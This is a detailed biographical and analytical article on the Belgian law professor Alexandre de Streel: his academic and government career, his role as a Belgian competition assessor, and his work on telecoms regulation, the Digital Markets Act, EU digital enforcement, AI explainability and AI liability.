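# Alexandre de Streel: career, main publications and advice on EU digital law

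## Education, government work and academic posts

Alexandre de Streel is a Belgian professor of European law at the University of Namur. He studies how the European Union controls powerful firms in telecommunications, online platforms and data, and the legal problems that artificial intelligence raises. He is also academic director of the digital research programme at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. His work matters to EU digital law because he has dealt with such rules as a Commission official, scholar, adviser to EU institutions and part-time decision-maker in competition cases.

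De Streel's career has repeatedly involved the European Commission and the European Parliament. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU legislation and enforces competition law in cases that affect trade between member states. The Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, amends and adopts those proposals jointly with the Council of national ministers.

Competition law sets general rules against cartels, abuse of a dominant position and harmful mergers. Authorities apply these rules case by case, mostly after the conduct has occurred. Sector regulation imposes duties in advance on one industry, such as telecommunications. For example, if a former telephone monopoly owns the only line into a house and refuses to let a rival use it, the rival needs an authority or a court to find that the refusal was an abuse under competition law, which can take years. A telecoms regulator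 can order access beforehand and set the price.

Since 2022 the EU has added three laws for the digital economy. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 imposes fixed duties on the largest digital platforms, called "gatekeepers". For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a rival's in search results. The Digital Services Act (DSA), also of 2022, governs how online intermediaries handle illegal content and requires the largest to assess and reduce wider risks to society. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk and bans a few uses.

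### Degrees and government posts

De Streel seems to have trained first in law and then in economics. The University of Namur's research portal lists a master's degree in law from the "Free University of Brussels", which could mean the French-speaking Université libre de Bruxelles or the Dutch-speaking Vrije Universiteit Brussel. His career in French-speaking Belgium makes the first more likely. The university's staff profile, *Alexandre De Streel*, omits the law degree and describes his economics degree from the Université catholique de Louvain as a "second degree". Neither source gives a year for the degree it lists.

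The first firm date in de Streel's career is 17 October 2006, when he defended his doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence, a postgraduate university founded by European governments. His thesis, *On the edge of antitrust* (de Streel, 2006), examined how competition law and sector regulation relate in European electronic communications. The lawyer Jacques Ziller supervised it and the economist Massimo Motta co-supervised it. Pierre Larouche of Tilburg University and Inge Bernaerts of the European Commission were the other members of the examining board. De Streel and Motta also wrote several chapters together on excessive prices under EU law, which are listed in the European University Institute's *Alexandre de Streel*.

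His biographies agree that he held three posts in public administration. According to *Alexandre de Streel*, a profile on the website of the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, he was the expert in charge of telecommunications regulation in the Commission's department for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. The same department later prepared the Commission's proposals for the DSA and the AI Act. The profile gives no dates for this job, but lists it last among his government posts, after one from 2010. If the list runs from newest to oldest, as in most biographies, he worked at the Commission before 2010.

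De Streel's 2010 post was at the Belgian Permanent Representation, the country's diplomatic mission to the EU, while Belgium held the rotating six-month presidency of the Council from July to December. He handled economic and employment policies, well outside telecoms. The country holding the presidency runs most meetings of ministers and of the national officials who prepare them, and negotiates with the Parliament on the Council's behalf. Bruegel lists him as a counsellor, while Barcelona School of Economics' *Alexandre de Streel* lists him as an attaché.

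He was more familiar with the subject than his publications on telecoms might suggest. The University of Namur still lists Economic and Monetary Union among his fields, and its research portal lists him as a participant in two projects on Belgian public finance. One, which began in 1998, compared the budgets and spending of Belgium's Communities and Regions, the federated entities that share power with the national government. The other, which began in January 2009, dealt with reform of the law governing their funding. He may have joined either project after it began.

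He also advised a Belgian deputy prime minister on European affairs. The Barcelona School of Economics calls him a "senior" adviser, but neither it nor Bruegel names the minister or dates the post. Belgian governments usually have several deputy prime ministers at once, one from each main coalition party, so the title alone does not identify the minister.

### Namur, CRIDS and NADI

De Streel was at Namur by the middle of 2006, some months before he defended his doctorate. *Antitrust and Sector-Specific Regulation in the European Union* (2006), his chapter in a book on access pricing, lists the university as his affiliation. That year he also supervised a Namur master's thesis in management, *The reform of article 82 EC* (2006), on the treaty article that then prohibited abuse of a dominant position. So he was already affiliated with the university when he went to the Permanent Representation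 in 2010. It is unclear whether he took leave or worked part-time.

The University of Namur lists five courses for him in 2026-2027: two on European Union law, one on the foundations of law, one on European competition law in the information society, and an economic analysis seminar. The seminar first appeared among his courses in 2025-2026, and the competition course has been there since at least 2023-2024. The competition course's older code contains the initials of the university's specialised master's degree in information technology law, so the course probably belongs to that programme.

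The degree grew out of the research centre where de Streel works, the Research Centre for Information, Law and Society (CRIDS). The centre's origins go back to the 1970s, when the Namur law professor Yves Poullet concluded that computing would raise legal problems that lawyers could not handle alone. Degrave, De Terwangne and colleagues (2018) recount this history in *Yves Poullet, un homme à multiples facettes*, in a volume of essays in his honour. Namur's law faculty, economics and management faculty and computing institute jointly set up the Centre de Recherche Informatique et Droit (CRID). It held its first public event in September 1979, a conference in Namur on databases, business and privacy attended by academics, officials and people from industry. Privacy and civil liberties were Poullet's favourite subjects, but the centre also worked on telecommunications, electronic commerce,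 intellectual property and computer crime.

Poullet directed CRID until he became rector of the university in 2010. Shortly before he left, the centre merged with two other Namur groups, one that assessed the social effects of technology and one that studied communication and the internet. At the merged centre, called CRIDS, sociologists, anthropologists, philosophers and communication scholars worked alongside the lawyers.

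CRIDS now has nine units, in which senior researchers supervise junior ones, covering subjects including electronic communications, privacy, media law, cybercrime and the ethics of technology. CRIDS's *Our team* reports 64 members and more than 2,500 publications since the centre began. It lists de Streel among the professors, not the heads of units, and gives his fields as digital platforms, antitrust, data governance and AI law. Christian Hocepied, a senior researcher at CRIDS, wrote with him on the ambiguities of European telecoms regulation.

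De Streel once directed the centre, according to Bruegel, the Barcelona School of Economics and European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, but none of them gives the dates of his term. University of Namur's *Yves Poullet* gives 31 August 2010 as the end of Poullet's directorship. By May 2022 the director was Hervé Jacquemin, according to Lexgo's *Leading specialist in digital law joins boutique law firm LIME* (2022). De Streel's term fell between those dates, though other people may also have held the post in that period.

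His other leadership post at Namur is at the Namur Digital Institute (NADI), which includes CRIDS. NADI has six research centres and about 150 researchers, who work on subjects ranging from software engineering and machine learning to security, ethics and legal reasoning. Lexxion's *Prof. Alexandre de Streel* lists him as a member of NADI's board while he was director of CRIDS. Later biographies from CERRE and Assas International's *Alexandre de Streel* describe him as the institute's chair.

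He may well still hold that post. The biography on his University of Namur profile does not mention it, but a French-language version of the profile lists him as president of the institute. That version is undated, but its biography matches the current English one word for word. It is harder to establish when he took over. Poullet's profile, which treats events of 2020 as recent, lists Poullet as co-chair without naming the other co-chair.

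### Visiting posts and scientific boards

De Streel is a visiting professor at Sciences Po in Paris and at the College of Europe in Bruges, a postgraduate institute where many future EU officials study. George Washington University's page *Alexandre De Streel* also lists him as a senior fellow at its competition lab.

His university profile lists past visiting posts at New York University Law School, where he was a Hauser Global Fellow, the European University Institute, the Singapore campus of Panthéon-Assas, the Barcelona Graduate School of Economics and the University of Louvain. The biographies give no years for these posts, but the European University Institute's page lists those in New York, Barcelona and at the Institute itself as current when he already chaired the Commission's expert group on online platforms. In CERRE's biography, he still chairs that group, but all three posts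 are in the past.

De Streel's post at Louvain seems to date from an earlier period. The European Internet Forum introduced him as a professor at both Namur and Louvain, while Bruegel describes the Louvain post as only a visiting professorship. Both also mention a fellowship at the European Institute of Public Administration in Maastricht, which the recent biographies no longer mention.

The fullest list of his scientific boards is on College of Europe's *Alexandre DE STREEL*. It has four:

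- the Centre for a Digital Society at the European University Institute in Italy
- the Centre for Competition Policy at the University of East Anglia in Britain
- the Knight-Georgetown Institute in the United States
- the Mannheim Centre for Competition and Innovation in Germany

The university's profile has the same list without East Anglia. Older biographies list him on the scientific committee of the Florence School of Regulation, which is also part of the European University Institute. He is also on the editorial board of the *Revue du droit des technologies de l'information*, a Belgian information technology law journal whose board Poullet chairs.

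### Assessor at the Belgian Competition Authority

An assessor is a part-time member of the Competition College, the panel that decides cases at the Belgian Competition Authority. The authority is an independent body that pursues cartels and abuses of dominance and reviews larger mergers. Its investigators, led by an auditor general, build a case and submit it to the College, which normally consists of the authority's president and two assessors. The College decides whether a firm has broken competition law and sets any fine. It can also order temporary measures while a case is running, and it can approve a merger, with or without conditions, or prohibit it.

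The European University Institute describes de Streel as a "part-time judge" at the Belgian Competition Authority. The term fairly describes the work, though the authority is an administrative body, not a court. Firms can challenge its decisions before the Market Court, a section of the Brussels Court of Appeal.

The Belgian government has twice approved de Streel's appointment as an assessor of the Belgian Competition Authority, each time for six years. On 6 September 2013, the council of ministers approved a draft royal decree naming a vice-president and nineteen other assessors (news.belgium.be, *Nomination des assesseurs de l'Autorité belge de la concurrence*, 2013). De Streel was one of nine on the French-language list. On 4 February 2022, the council approved a second draft decree with sixteen names (news.belgium.be, *Benoeming van de assessoren van de Belgische Mededingingsautoriteit*,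 2022). Eight of them, including de Streel, had also been on the 2013 list. The economy minister at the time proposed the names in each case. The 2022 draft then went to the King for signature, so the term began slightly after the approval date.

Competition law is a small field in Belgium, and assessors also work together in other roles. In 2024, de Streel wrote a 221-page report on competition among online platforms in Belgium with Christian Huveneers, who is on both lists, and the CRIDS researcher Florian Jacques. The federal economy ministry commissioned it.

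De Streel's first six-year term, counted from September 2013, would have ended in the autumn of 2019, more than two years before the government approved his second. The government's announcements do not explain the gap. In a notice of 8 February 2022, *Benoeming van de assessoren van de Belgische Mededingingsautoriteit*, the Belgian Competition Authority thanked the assessors who would no longer sit in the Colleges. This suggests that members of the 2013 panel stayed in place until the government replaced them, but the evidence is weak and does not show whether de Streel heard cases during the gap. His second term should run until early 2028.

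## Competition law and regulation, from telecoms to digital platforms

The subject of de Streel's doctoral thesis raises the question of when general competition law is enough to control a powerful firm and when the firm's industry needs its own rules. He answered this question for telecoms in a later article, *The Relationship between Competition Law and Sector Specific Regulation* (2008).

### When an industry needs its own rules

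De Streel started from market failures, cases where a market left alone does not serve the public well. The two that matter most in telecoms are excessive market power and externalities. A firm with excessive market power can keep prices high or neglect innovation because rivals cannot challenge it. An externality is an effect, good or bad, that one person's decision has on others. Someone who joins a telephone network makes it more useful to everyone already on it but gets nothing for doing so, so fewer people may join than would be best overall.

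Both failures can come from the structure of a market or from the behaviour of firms. For example, the cost of digging up streets to lay a second network is a structural cause, and a dominant firm's pricing below cost to drive out a rival is a behavioural one. De Streel concluded that competition law should deal with behaviour and sector regulation with structure, so regulators should apply sector rules only where there are structural barriers to entry, whether economic or legal, or network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it.

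De Streel wanted the test for selecting telecoms markets to be very demanding, because regulators can intervene so easily once a market has been selected. A competition authority must show that a firm did something unlawful, but a telecoms regulator only has to select a market and find a powerful firm in it before imposing duties. Regulating a market by mistake can be expensive if it delays new services. He cited an estimate by the economist Jerry Hausman that the late introduction of mobile telephony had cost $100 billion, at a time when the American telecoms industry earned about $180 billion a year.

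De Streel acknowledged that the border between structure and behaviour is not sharp, and the European Commission had often crossed it. In 1996 it closed a competition case against Deutsche Telekom on condition that the German government open its telecoms markets. Between 1990 and 2006 it blocked 2.2% of mergers in information and communications technology, compared with 0.6% across the economy. Pierre Larouche, later one of de Streel's thesis examiners, had argued in 2000 that the Commission was stretching competition law too far.

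De Streel thought the Commission's approach could be justified in this industry. The former monopolies owed much of their dominance to past legal protection rather than to investments made under competition, so there was less reason to fear that intervention would discourage such investments. He did not want the Commission to extend the approach to other industries, and he found the economic reasoning in some of its merger decisions weak.

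### How EU telecoms law selects a market

Before imposing market-power duties, a telecoms regulator has to establish that a market meets three criteria. They are now in the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018:

1. High and lasting barriers, whether structural, legal or regulatory, keep new firms out.
2. The market is not moving towards effective competition behind those barriers within the period under review.
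3. Competition law alone cannot deal adequately with the problem, for instance because an authority would have to intervene often or very quickly.

If the market meets all three, the regulator defines its exact boundaries. It asks whether a firm that controlled the whole supply of a product could profitably raise the price by a small but lasting amount. If too many customers would switch to another product, that product belongs in the market too. The regulator then looks for a firm with significant market power, the equivalent of dominance in competition law. Finally, it chooses proportionate duties for that firm from a list: publishing terms, treating rivals equally, keeping separate accounts, giving access to the network and accepting price controls.

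Calls to mobile phones are a good example, which de Streel (2004) worked through in detail in *Remedies in the European Electronic Communications Sector*. The chapter grew out of a presentation he gave while a telecoms expert at the Commission, so he must have held that post by 2004.

When a Vodafone customer calls an Orange customer, only Orange can connect the call, and Vodafone pays it a "termination charge" for doing so. In Europe the caller normally pays for the whole call. Suppose that connecting the call costs Orange one cent a minute and that it charges Vodafone ten. Vodafone cannot reach the Orange customer through another network, so it pays and passes the cost on to the caller. The Orange customer does not pay the charge and so has little reason to switch networks because of it.

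Each network may therefore be a separate market, in which case Orange has 100% of the market for connecting calls to its subscribers, however few it has. The barrier to entry is lasting because no newcomer can connect those calls. A new mobile network does not bring competition either, because it only gains the same control over calls to its own customers. Competition law is a poor remedy because an authority would have to set a fair price for every operator and keep updating it. A regulator can cap the charge in advance at a level close to cost.

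De Streel added that the result depends on the facts. Families may choose a network partly by what it costs relatives to call them, and people can sometimes avoid the charge by calling back or using several SIM cards. If enough people did these things, the market would be wider than one network. He also distinguished the problem from a natural monopoly, where building a second network would be wasteful. A country has several mobile networks, and the problem arises because one person chooses the network while another pays.

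The Commission publishes a list of markets that national regulators should examine. The list had 18 markets in 2003, seven in 2007 and two in December 2020. Call termination stayed on the 2007 list, but the Commission removed it in 2020 as it introduced EU-wide price caps.

De Streel criticised how regulators had used the system up to 2008. The law required them to choose proportionate duties, but they generally imposed all five kinds in every market the Commission recommended. He thought this was partly because the Commission judged them on current prices and the number of competitors, and hardly at all on investment or innovation. He conceded that he could not prove they had regulated too much, since that would require a full comparison of costs and benefits. But he wanted them to be "less hypocritical" about expanding regulation while promising to reduce it.

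He also thought the EU was wrong to borrow the methods of competition law for telecoms regulation. Those methods suited stable industries in which similar firms competed mainly on price. They needed adapting for fast-changing industries and for two-sided markets, where one firm serves two groups that depend on each other, such as advertisers and readers. Like Larouche, he preferred an economic concept designed for regulation, such as the "bottleneck", meaning an input that rivals need and cannot realistically replace.

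### The New Competition Tool

In 2020 the Commission considered a New Competition Tool that would have combined features of competition law and regulation. The tool would have let it investigate a market and impose remedies without finding that any firm had broken the law. The Commission requested several expert studies. Motta co-wrote one on when the Commission should be able to intervene, according to CERRE's *Interplay between the new competition tool and sector-specific regulation in the EU* (2020). De Streel and Larouche wrote another on how the tool would work alongside sector rules.

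Larouche and de Streel (2020), in *Interplay between the New Competition Tool and Sector-Specific Regulation in the EU*, describe two kinds of problem that the Commission wanted the tool to address. In some markets, one firm may soon gain nearly all customers through network effects, and competition law can do little until that firm is dominant. In others, a few sellers may use algorithms to follow each other's prices without making an agreement, so there is no cartel to punish. Under the tool, the Commission could have ordered firms to change their behaviour or even their structure, but not fined them.

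The Commission was still deciding whether the tool should cover the whole economy or only certain sectors, such as digital markets, and whether it should apply only to dominant firms. Larouche and de Streel recommended covering the whole economy, including industries with their own regulators. Sector rules can miss problems that are new or too rare to justify a permanent rule. They thought the Commission should explain the economic harm in each case but should not have to define markets as competition law does. They called telecoms regulation's experience with methods borrowed from competition law "at best inconclusive".

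BEREC, the body that brings together Europe's telecoms regulators, feared that the tool would lead to inconsistent decisions and that firms would look for the most favourable authority. It warned that the uncertainty could discourage investment. Larouche and de Streel accepted that the tool would overlap with sector regulation, and proposed to manage the overlap through cooperation at every stage:

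- A sector regulator could ask the Commission to investigate a problem that it had no power to solve.
- The two could exchange confidential information during the investigation.
- The regulator could give an opinion on the draft decision, and the Commission would have to take "utmost account" of it. In telecoms law, the Court of Justice has interpreted this phrase as a duty to follow the advice or give reasons for departing from it.
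- If the regulator turned out to have the necessary powers after all, the Commission would recommend action and leave the decision to the regulator.
- If a firm could not comply with both a national sector rule and an EU remedy under the tool, the EU remedy would prevail.

De Streel had taken a somewhat different position in 2008, when he thought that courts, not competition authorities, should correct the mistakes of telecoms regulators. In 2010 the Court of Justice confirmed that Deutsche Telekom could be liable for abusing its dominance even though the German regulator had approved its prices. By 2020 de Streel and Larouche were treating the overlap between competition law and regulation as a strength. He may have changed his mind, or accepted that the Court had settled the matter.

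The Commission never proposed the New Competition Tool as a separate law. In December 2020 it proposed the DMA, which includes market investigations with a much narrower purpose. The Commission can use these investigations to designate gatekeepers that do not meet the usual size thresholds, to deal with systematic non-compliance and to examine whether the law should cover new services or practices.

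### How the Digital Markets Act compares

The DMA as adopted in 2022 differs from what Larouche and de Streel recommended for the New Competition Tool in several ways.

| | Larouche and de Streel on the tool (2020) | DMA as adopted (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole economy | Listed digital services, such as search engines, app stores and social networks |
| Starting point | A structural problem in a market | A firm that meets tests of size and importance |
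| Market definition | Not required in the competition-law sense | Not required in the competition-law sense |
| Duties | The Commission designs them after an investigation | The law lists them in advance for all gatekeepers |
| Sector regulators | They give opinions on draft decisions | They advise the Commission through a high-level group |

The two approaches match closely only in that neither requires the Commission to define markets as it would in a competition case. This does not show that the study influenced the DMA, because others had criticised market definition long before, including the economist Martin Hellwig, whose 2009 work the study cites. The DMA's idea of a gatekeeper, a firm that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, also resembles the "bottleneck" that de Streel favoured in 2008, but he had taken that idea from others too.

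Some of the DMA's duties are more fixed than others. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from different services without the user's consent, and this rule applies as written. For other duties, such as letting rival devices work with a phone's operating system, the Commission can specify what a particular firm must do. In March 2025, it set out how Apple should open iPhone features to makers of other devices. With fixed duties, the Commission avoids a long telecoms-style analysis of each market but has less room to fit the remedy to the problem, and de Streel had criticised telecoms regulators for imposing the same duties everywhere.

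His more recent work covers enforcement in more detail. In *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), de Streel and Zach Meyers, CERRE's director of research, recommend that regulators across EU digital regulation begin with guidance and persuasion and move to sanctions only when necessary. They want competitors, business users and consumers to report violations and help design remedies, and civil society groups and independent auditors to provide further checks. They also recommend that the Commission hire more engineers and data scientists so that it depends less on outside consultants. They argue that strict rules need a careful assessment of their effect on innovation, and that the absence of European companies from a sector is not a good enough reason to regulate it more heavily.

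Proportionate enforcement is particularly difficult where the DMA overlaps with other laws. Opening a phone to rival app stores gives users more choice but can also expose them to unsafe software. The DMA allows gatekeepers to protect security and privacy but, as CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) points out, does not explain in detail how to weigh a small security risk against a large gain in competition. Firms can exploit this by using one policy aim to resist another. In a separate paper, de Streel and Giorgio Monti, a competition lawyer and CERRE research fellow, call for clearer coordination between the DMA and the EU's other laws. Without it, they expect conflicting remedies and higher compliance costs.

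### Who should supervise the platforms

De Streel and Monti examined the supervision of platforms in a 2022 CERRE report, *Improving institutional design to better supervise digital platforms*. De Streel and Meyers cite it to support their argument that the EU created its digital enforcement regimes largely independently of each other and now needs to coordinate them.

De Streel and Meyers consider coordination especially weak between authorities that enforce different laws. The DMA's High-Level Group brings together five European networks of regulators, covering telecoms, competition, consumer protection, data protection and media. But it deals only with the DMA and cannot take up individual cases. They also criticise the group's lack of transparency.

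Their more ambitious proposal is a European System of Digital Regulators, made up of a new European Digital Agency and a digital regulator in each member state. The heads of the national regulators would take part in the agency's main decisions. National regulators would also check firms' compliance, handle complaints, settle disputes and possibly supervise smaller firms themselves. The model is eurozone banking, where the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks together with national authorities.

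De Streel and Meyers say that one option is for the agency to take over the Commission's enforcement powers under the DMA, the DSA and other digital laws, and that the choice should depend on the costs and benefits. The argument for this is that the Commission's jobs conflict, since it proposes laws, enforces them, evaluates its own work and negotiates with foreign governments whose companies it regulates. A smaller reform would put these jobs in separate teams inside the Commission, while a larger one would split the Commission into a political executive, a regulatory authority and an agency for the internal market.

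This is de Streel's latest detailed proposal on DMA enforcement. CERRE, whose members include some of the firms the agency would supervise, republished it in *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026).

Perhaps the most serious objection is legal. Under the Court of Justice's *Meroni* ruling of 1958, EU institutions may not give agencies wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The Court relaxed this in 2014, when it upheld the power of the EU's securities markets agency, ESMA, to restrict certain trades. An agency may now exercise some discretion if the law sets precise limits. In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) still consider independent authorities "constitutionally fragile without EU treaty change", but they write in their comparison of reform proposals that CERRE's agency would "not necessarily" need such a change.

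The banking model is a weak answer to this objection because the EU treaties specifically allow member states to give the European Central Bank supervisory tasks, but contain no similar provision for a digital regulator. ESMA is a better precedent, and Larouche and de Streel had noted the Court's ruling on it in their 2020 study. The DMA's relatively precise duties should also be easier to delegate than the DSA's broad rules on risks to society.

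There are also practical objections. Bruegel (2026) weighed the difficulty of moving enforcement out of the Commission against the likely gain in accuracy. It recommended an independent agency for the DSA but found that one might currently be unsuitable for the DMA and the AI Act. National governments are another obstacle because they defend their own regulators, as Zenner and Koomen point out in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (2026). Ireland, for instance, hosts most of the large American platforms and has guarded its role in supervising them.

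In September 2026, Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen, a technology and democracy analyst, called for a European digital agency, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for Euronews in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*. De Streel was not among them. Zenner and Koomen treat CERRE's agency as an earlier proposal and recommend a more gradual route. The EU would first set up a forum for its digital regulators, then turn an existing agency that manages health and digital funding into an enforcement body during the 2028–2034 budget period. Full independence would come later, through treaty reform.

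## Explaining AI decisions and paying for the harm AI causes

De Streel has worked on AI since at least 2017, when he and Hervé Jacquemin of CRIDS edited a French-language book on AI and the law. Since then, he has mainly studied in this field what people can find out about an AI system's decisions and who should pay when one causes harm. He worked on both questions with co-authors from other disciplines.

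In *Expliquer l'inexplicable ou le droit domptant l'intelligence artificielle*, de Streel and Lognoul use bank lending to show why explaining AI decisions matters. If a bank has discriminated by skin colour, an AI system that learns from its past lending decisions will do the same. Because the system is opaque, a rejected customer will struggle to prove the discrimination in court.

### Which laws require an explanation

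Michael Lognoul was then writing a doctorate at CRIDS on explainability, the degree to which people can learn how an AI system works or why it reached a decision. He and de Streel worked with two Namur computer scientists, Benoît Frénay and his doctoral student Adrien Bibal. Frénay specialises in machine learning, in which a computer derives a model from data instead of following a programmer's rules. Bibal had degrees in computer science and philosophy.

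The four wrote *Explaining the Black Box* (de Streel, Bibal and colleagues, 2020), a short CERRE paper on EU rules for automated systems. They prepared it for an event that Facebook, Microsoft, Vodafone and the British regulator Ofcom supported or contributed to. Their longer journal article, *Legal requirements on explainability in machine learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020), also covers the duties of public authorities and contains most of the technical detail.

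Private firms' main duty to explain AI decisions comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. This duty covers decisions that use personal data, involve no human and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The firm must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and let the person contest the decision.

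In 2020 lawyers disagreed about whether this included a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The GDPR mentions one only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. A minority of scholars concluded from this that there was no such right, because the Parliament had tried and failed to put it in the binding text. Most scholars used the recital to interpret the binding articles, and Bibal and colleagues leaned towards their view.

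Other laws ask for more or less than this. Bibal and colleagues sort the duties of private firms into four levels, from weakest to strongest:

| Level | What the firm must disclose | Example | What this takes technically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main factors and their relative importance | Online marketplaces must explain how they rank offers | Most models allow it, even opaque ones |
| 2 | Every factor in a decision | Belgian insurers must tell customers the criteria behind their premiums | Most models allow it, but the list may be very long |
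| 3 | How the factors combined to produce a decision | The GDPR, on one reading | A simple model, or a simple approximation of an opaque one |
| 4 | The whole model | Investment firms must inform regulators about their trading algorithms on request | A model simple enough to understand in full |

The GDPR could belong at level 2 or level 3. In their guidance, Europe's data protection authorities tell firms to give the "rationale" behind a decision or the "criteria" for it, as if these were the same, but a list of criteria does not show how the model combined them.

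A simple model can predict house prices by adding up weighted factors, and the weights show how much each factor matters. If the factors are on the same scale, weights of 5 for the number of rooms and 2.5 for the age of the house mean that rooms count twice as much as age. A neural network has no such readable weights, but an analyst can randomly scramble one factor's values and measure how much worse the predictions become. To explain a single decision, the analyst can use a technique called LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions for many slightly different versions of the case. The simple model describes how the network behaves only for cases similar to that one.

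De Streel and colleagues concluded that firms mainly have to trade accuracy for explainability when the law requires the strongest level of explainability, which would exclude opaque models. Their example of that level is less convincing, because an investment firm can give a regulator its code, trading limits and test results without anyone understanding the whole model.

Public authorities have stronger duties because they must always give reasons for their decisions, whether or not they use AI. An administration must state the facts and legal grounds, and a judge must also answer the parties' arguments. An AI system that replaced either would have to do the same. In 2020 Bibal and colleagues found little research on systems that answer arguments. Large language models can now write such answers easily, but the text may not reflect how the system reached its decision.

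Bibal and colleagues thought the law seemed to require an explanation that makes sense to the person receiving it, even if it does not describe the underlying mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with another purpose they give for explanations, to let a judge check whether a decision rests on an illegal criterion, because a plausible explanation could hide that criterion.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank decides on mortgages with a decision tree, a series of simple questions. The bank checks first whether the applicant earns at least €2,500 a month, then which district the home is in, and finally whether the loan exceeds that district's limit. An applicant who earns €3,000 a month asks to borrow 95% of the price of a home in a district where the limit is 90%, so the bank refuses.

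To explain the decision, the bank only has to describe her path through the tree. Her income was high enough, but the loan was too large a share of the home's price. She can then look for a cheaper home or a less strict bank, two of the options that de Streel and colleagues mention. A list of the model's main factors would help her less because it would not show which one decided her case.

To explain the whole model, the bank would have to disclose every branch. Most branches would be of little use to her, but some might show that buyers in another district can borrow 95%. If the residents of the two districts differ in ethnic origin, the district may be a proxy for that illegal criterion. Her own path would not reveal this, so a court or regulator looking for discrimination needs the whole model, or at least test results for many applicants.

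### Explanation rights since 2020

The Court of Justice has since settled much of the argument about the GDPR. In December 2023 it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled on a mobile operator's refusal to give a customer a €10-a-month contract. It held that the firm responsible for the automated assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result, which is close to level 3.

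The AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit assessment. People can invoke it if a decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it also applies when a human makes the final decision. But "main elements" is as unclear as the GDPR guidance was, since it could mean a list of factors or an account of how they combined.

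The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, before most of its duties for high-risk systems applied. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and the Parliament approved the final agreement on 16 June 2026 (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The changes entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. De Smedt notes in *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) that the extra time helps firms waiting for technical standards and guidance.

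The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act from these duties. But it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive, that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real", and that the EU has mostly gained time.

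### Fault, strict and product liability

De Streel worked with Miriam Buiten, a specialist in law and economics at the University of St. Gallen, and Martin Peitz, an economist at the University of Mannheim, on compensation for harm caused by AI. CERRE published their report, *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2021), in March 2021. They developed it into an article, *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022), which appeared first as a working paper and then in a law journal in 2023.

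They compare three kinds of liability for people who have no contract with whoever harmed them:

- **Fault liability** is the normal rule in EU countries. The victim must prove that the other party was careless, that the victim suffered harm and that the carelessness caused it. For some situations, the law presumes fault or causation unless the other party proves otherwise.
- **Strict liability** is a duty to compensate for harm whether or not the person liable was careless. Many countries apply it to dangerous activities, such as running a nuclear plant, but often cap the compensation. The victim usually still has to prove what caused the harm.
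- **Product liability** is an EU form of strict liability, dating from a 1985 directive. The producer of a defective product must pay for injury and some property damage, however careful it was. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

AI complicates all three. Suppose a doctor relies on a diagnostic tool that misses a cancer. If the tool is usually more accurate than doctors, it is hard to call the doctor careless for relying on it, and one mistake may not make the tool defective. The producer may not have been able to foresee the mistake, and the patient may not be able to show whether the software, the data or the doctor caused it.

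### Choosing between fault and strict liability

Buiten and colleagues judge a liability rule mainly by whether it makes people take precautions that are worth their cost. Suppose, in an example that does not come from their work, that a producer can spend €40 on care to cut the chance of a €1,000 harm from 10% to 4%. Expected harm falls from €100 to €40, so the €40 spent on care saves society €60.

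| | Without care | With care |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost to society | €100 | €80 |
| Producer's cost under fault liability, if victims can prove carelessness in 30% of cases | €30 | €40 |
| Producer's cost under strict liability, if victims always recover in full | €100 | €80 |

The producer saves €10 by being careless under fault liability, but saves €20 by being careful under strict liability, because it then bears the whole cost to society. Buiten and colleagues see the main advantage of strict liability in the fact that a court does not need to know how much care was appropriate.

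But making proof easier can matter as much as the choice of rule. Fault liability would also work in this example if victims could prove carelessness in more than 40% of cases, because a careless producer would then expect to pay more than the €40 that care costs. Strict liability can also fail if victims cannot prove what caused the harm. Even a careful producer pays under this rule, so care is worthwhile only if victims recover in more than two-thirds of cases.

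The example leaves out whether the producer sells the product at all. A careful producer's cost is €40 under fault liability and €80 under strict liability. A producer that earns €60 from the product before these costs will sell it only under fault liability. Strict liability gives the better result if nobody else benefits, because the product costs society more than it brings in. If other people gain €50 from it, for example through safer roads, strict liability keeps a useful product off the market.

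This is the authors' main concern about innovation. They add that a start-up may be unable to bear the risk of a large claim. Compulsory insurance would help, but could weaken the incentive to be careful. Liability can also encourage innovation by rewarding safer designs and making customers more willing to use them.

Full compensation gives victims less reason to prevent accidents that they could avoid cheaply. The type of risk also matters. When a firm's products cause many separate accidents, a court can compare its accident rate with an acceptable one. It cannot easily do this for a rare failure that harms many people at once, such as an AI security system missing a data breach, so the authors find strict liability more practical for such risks.

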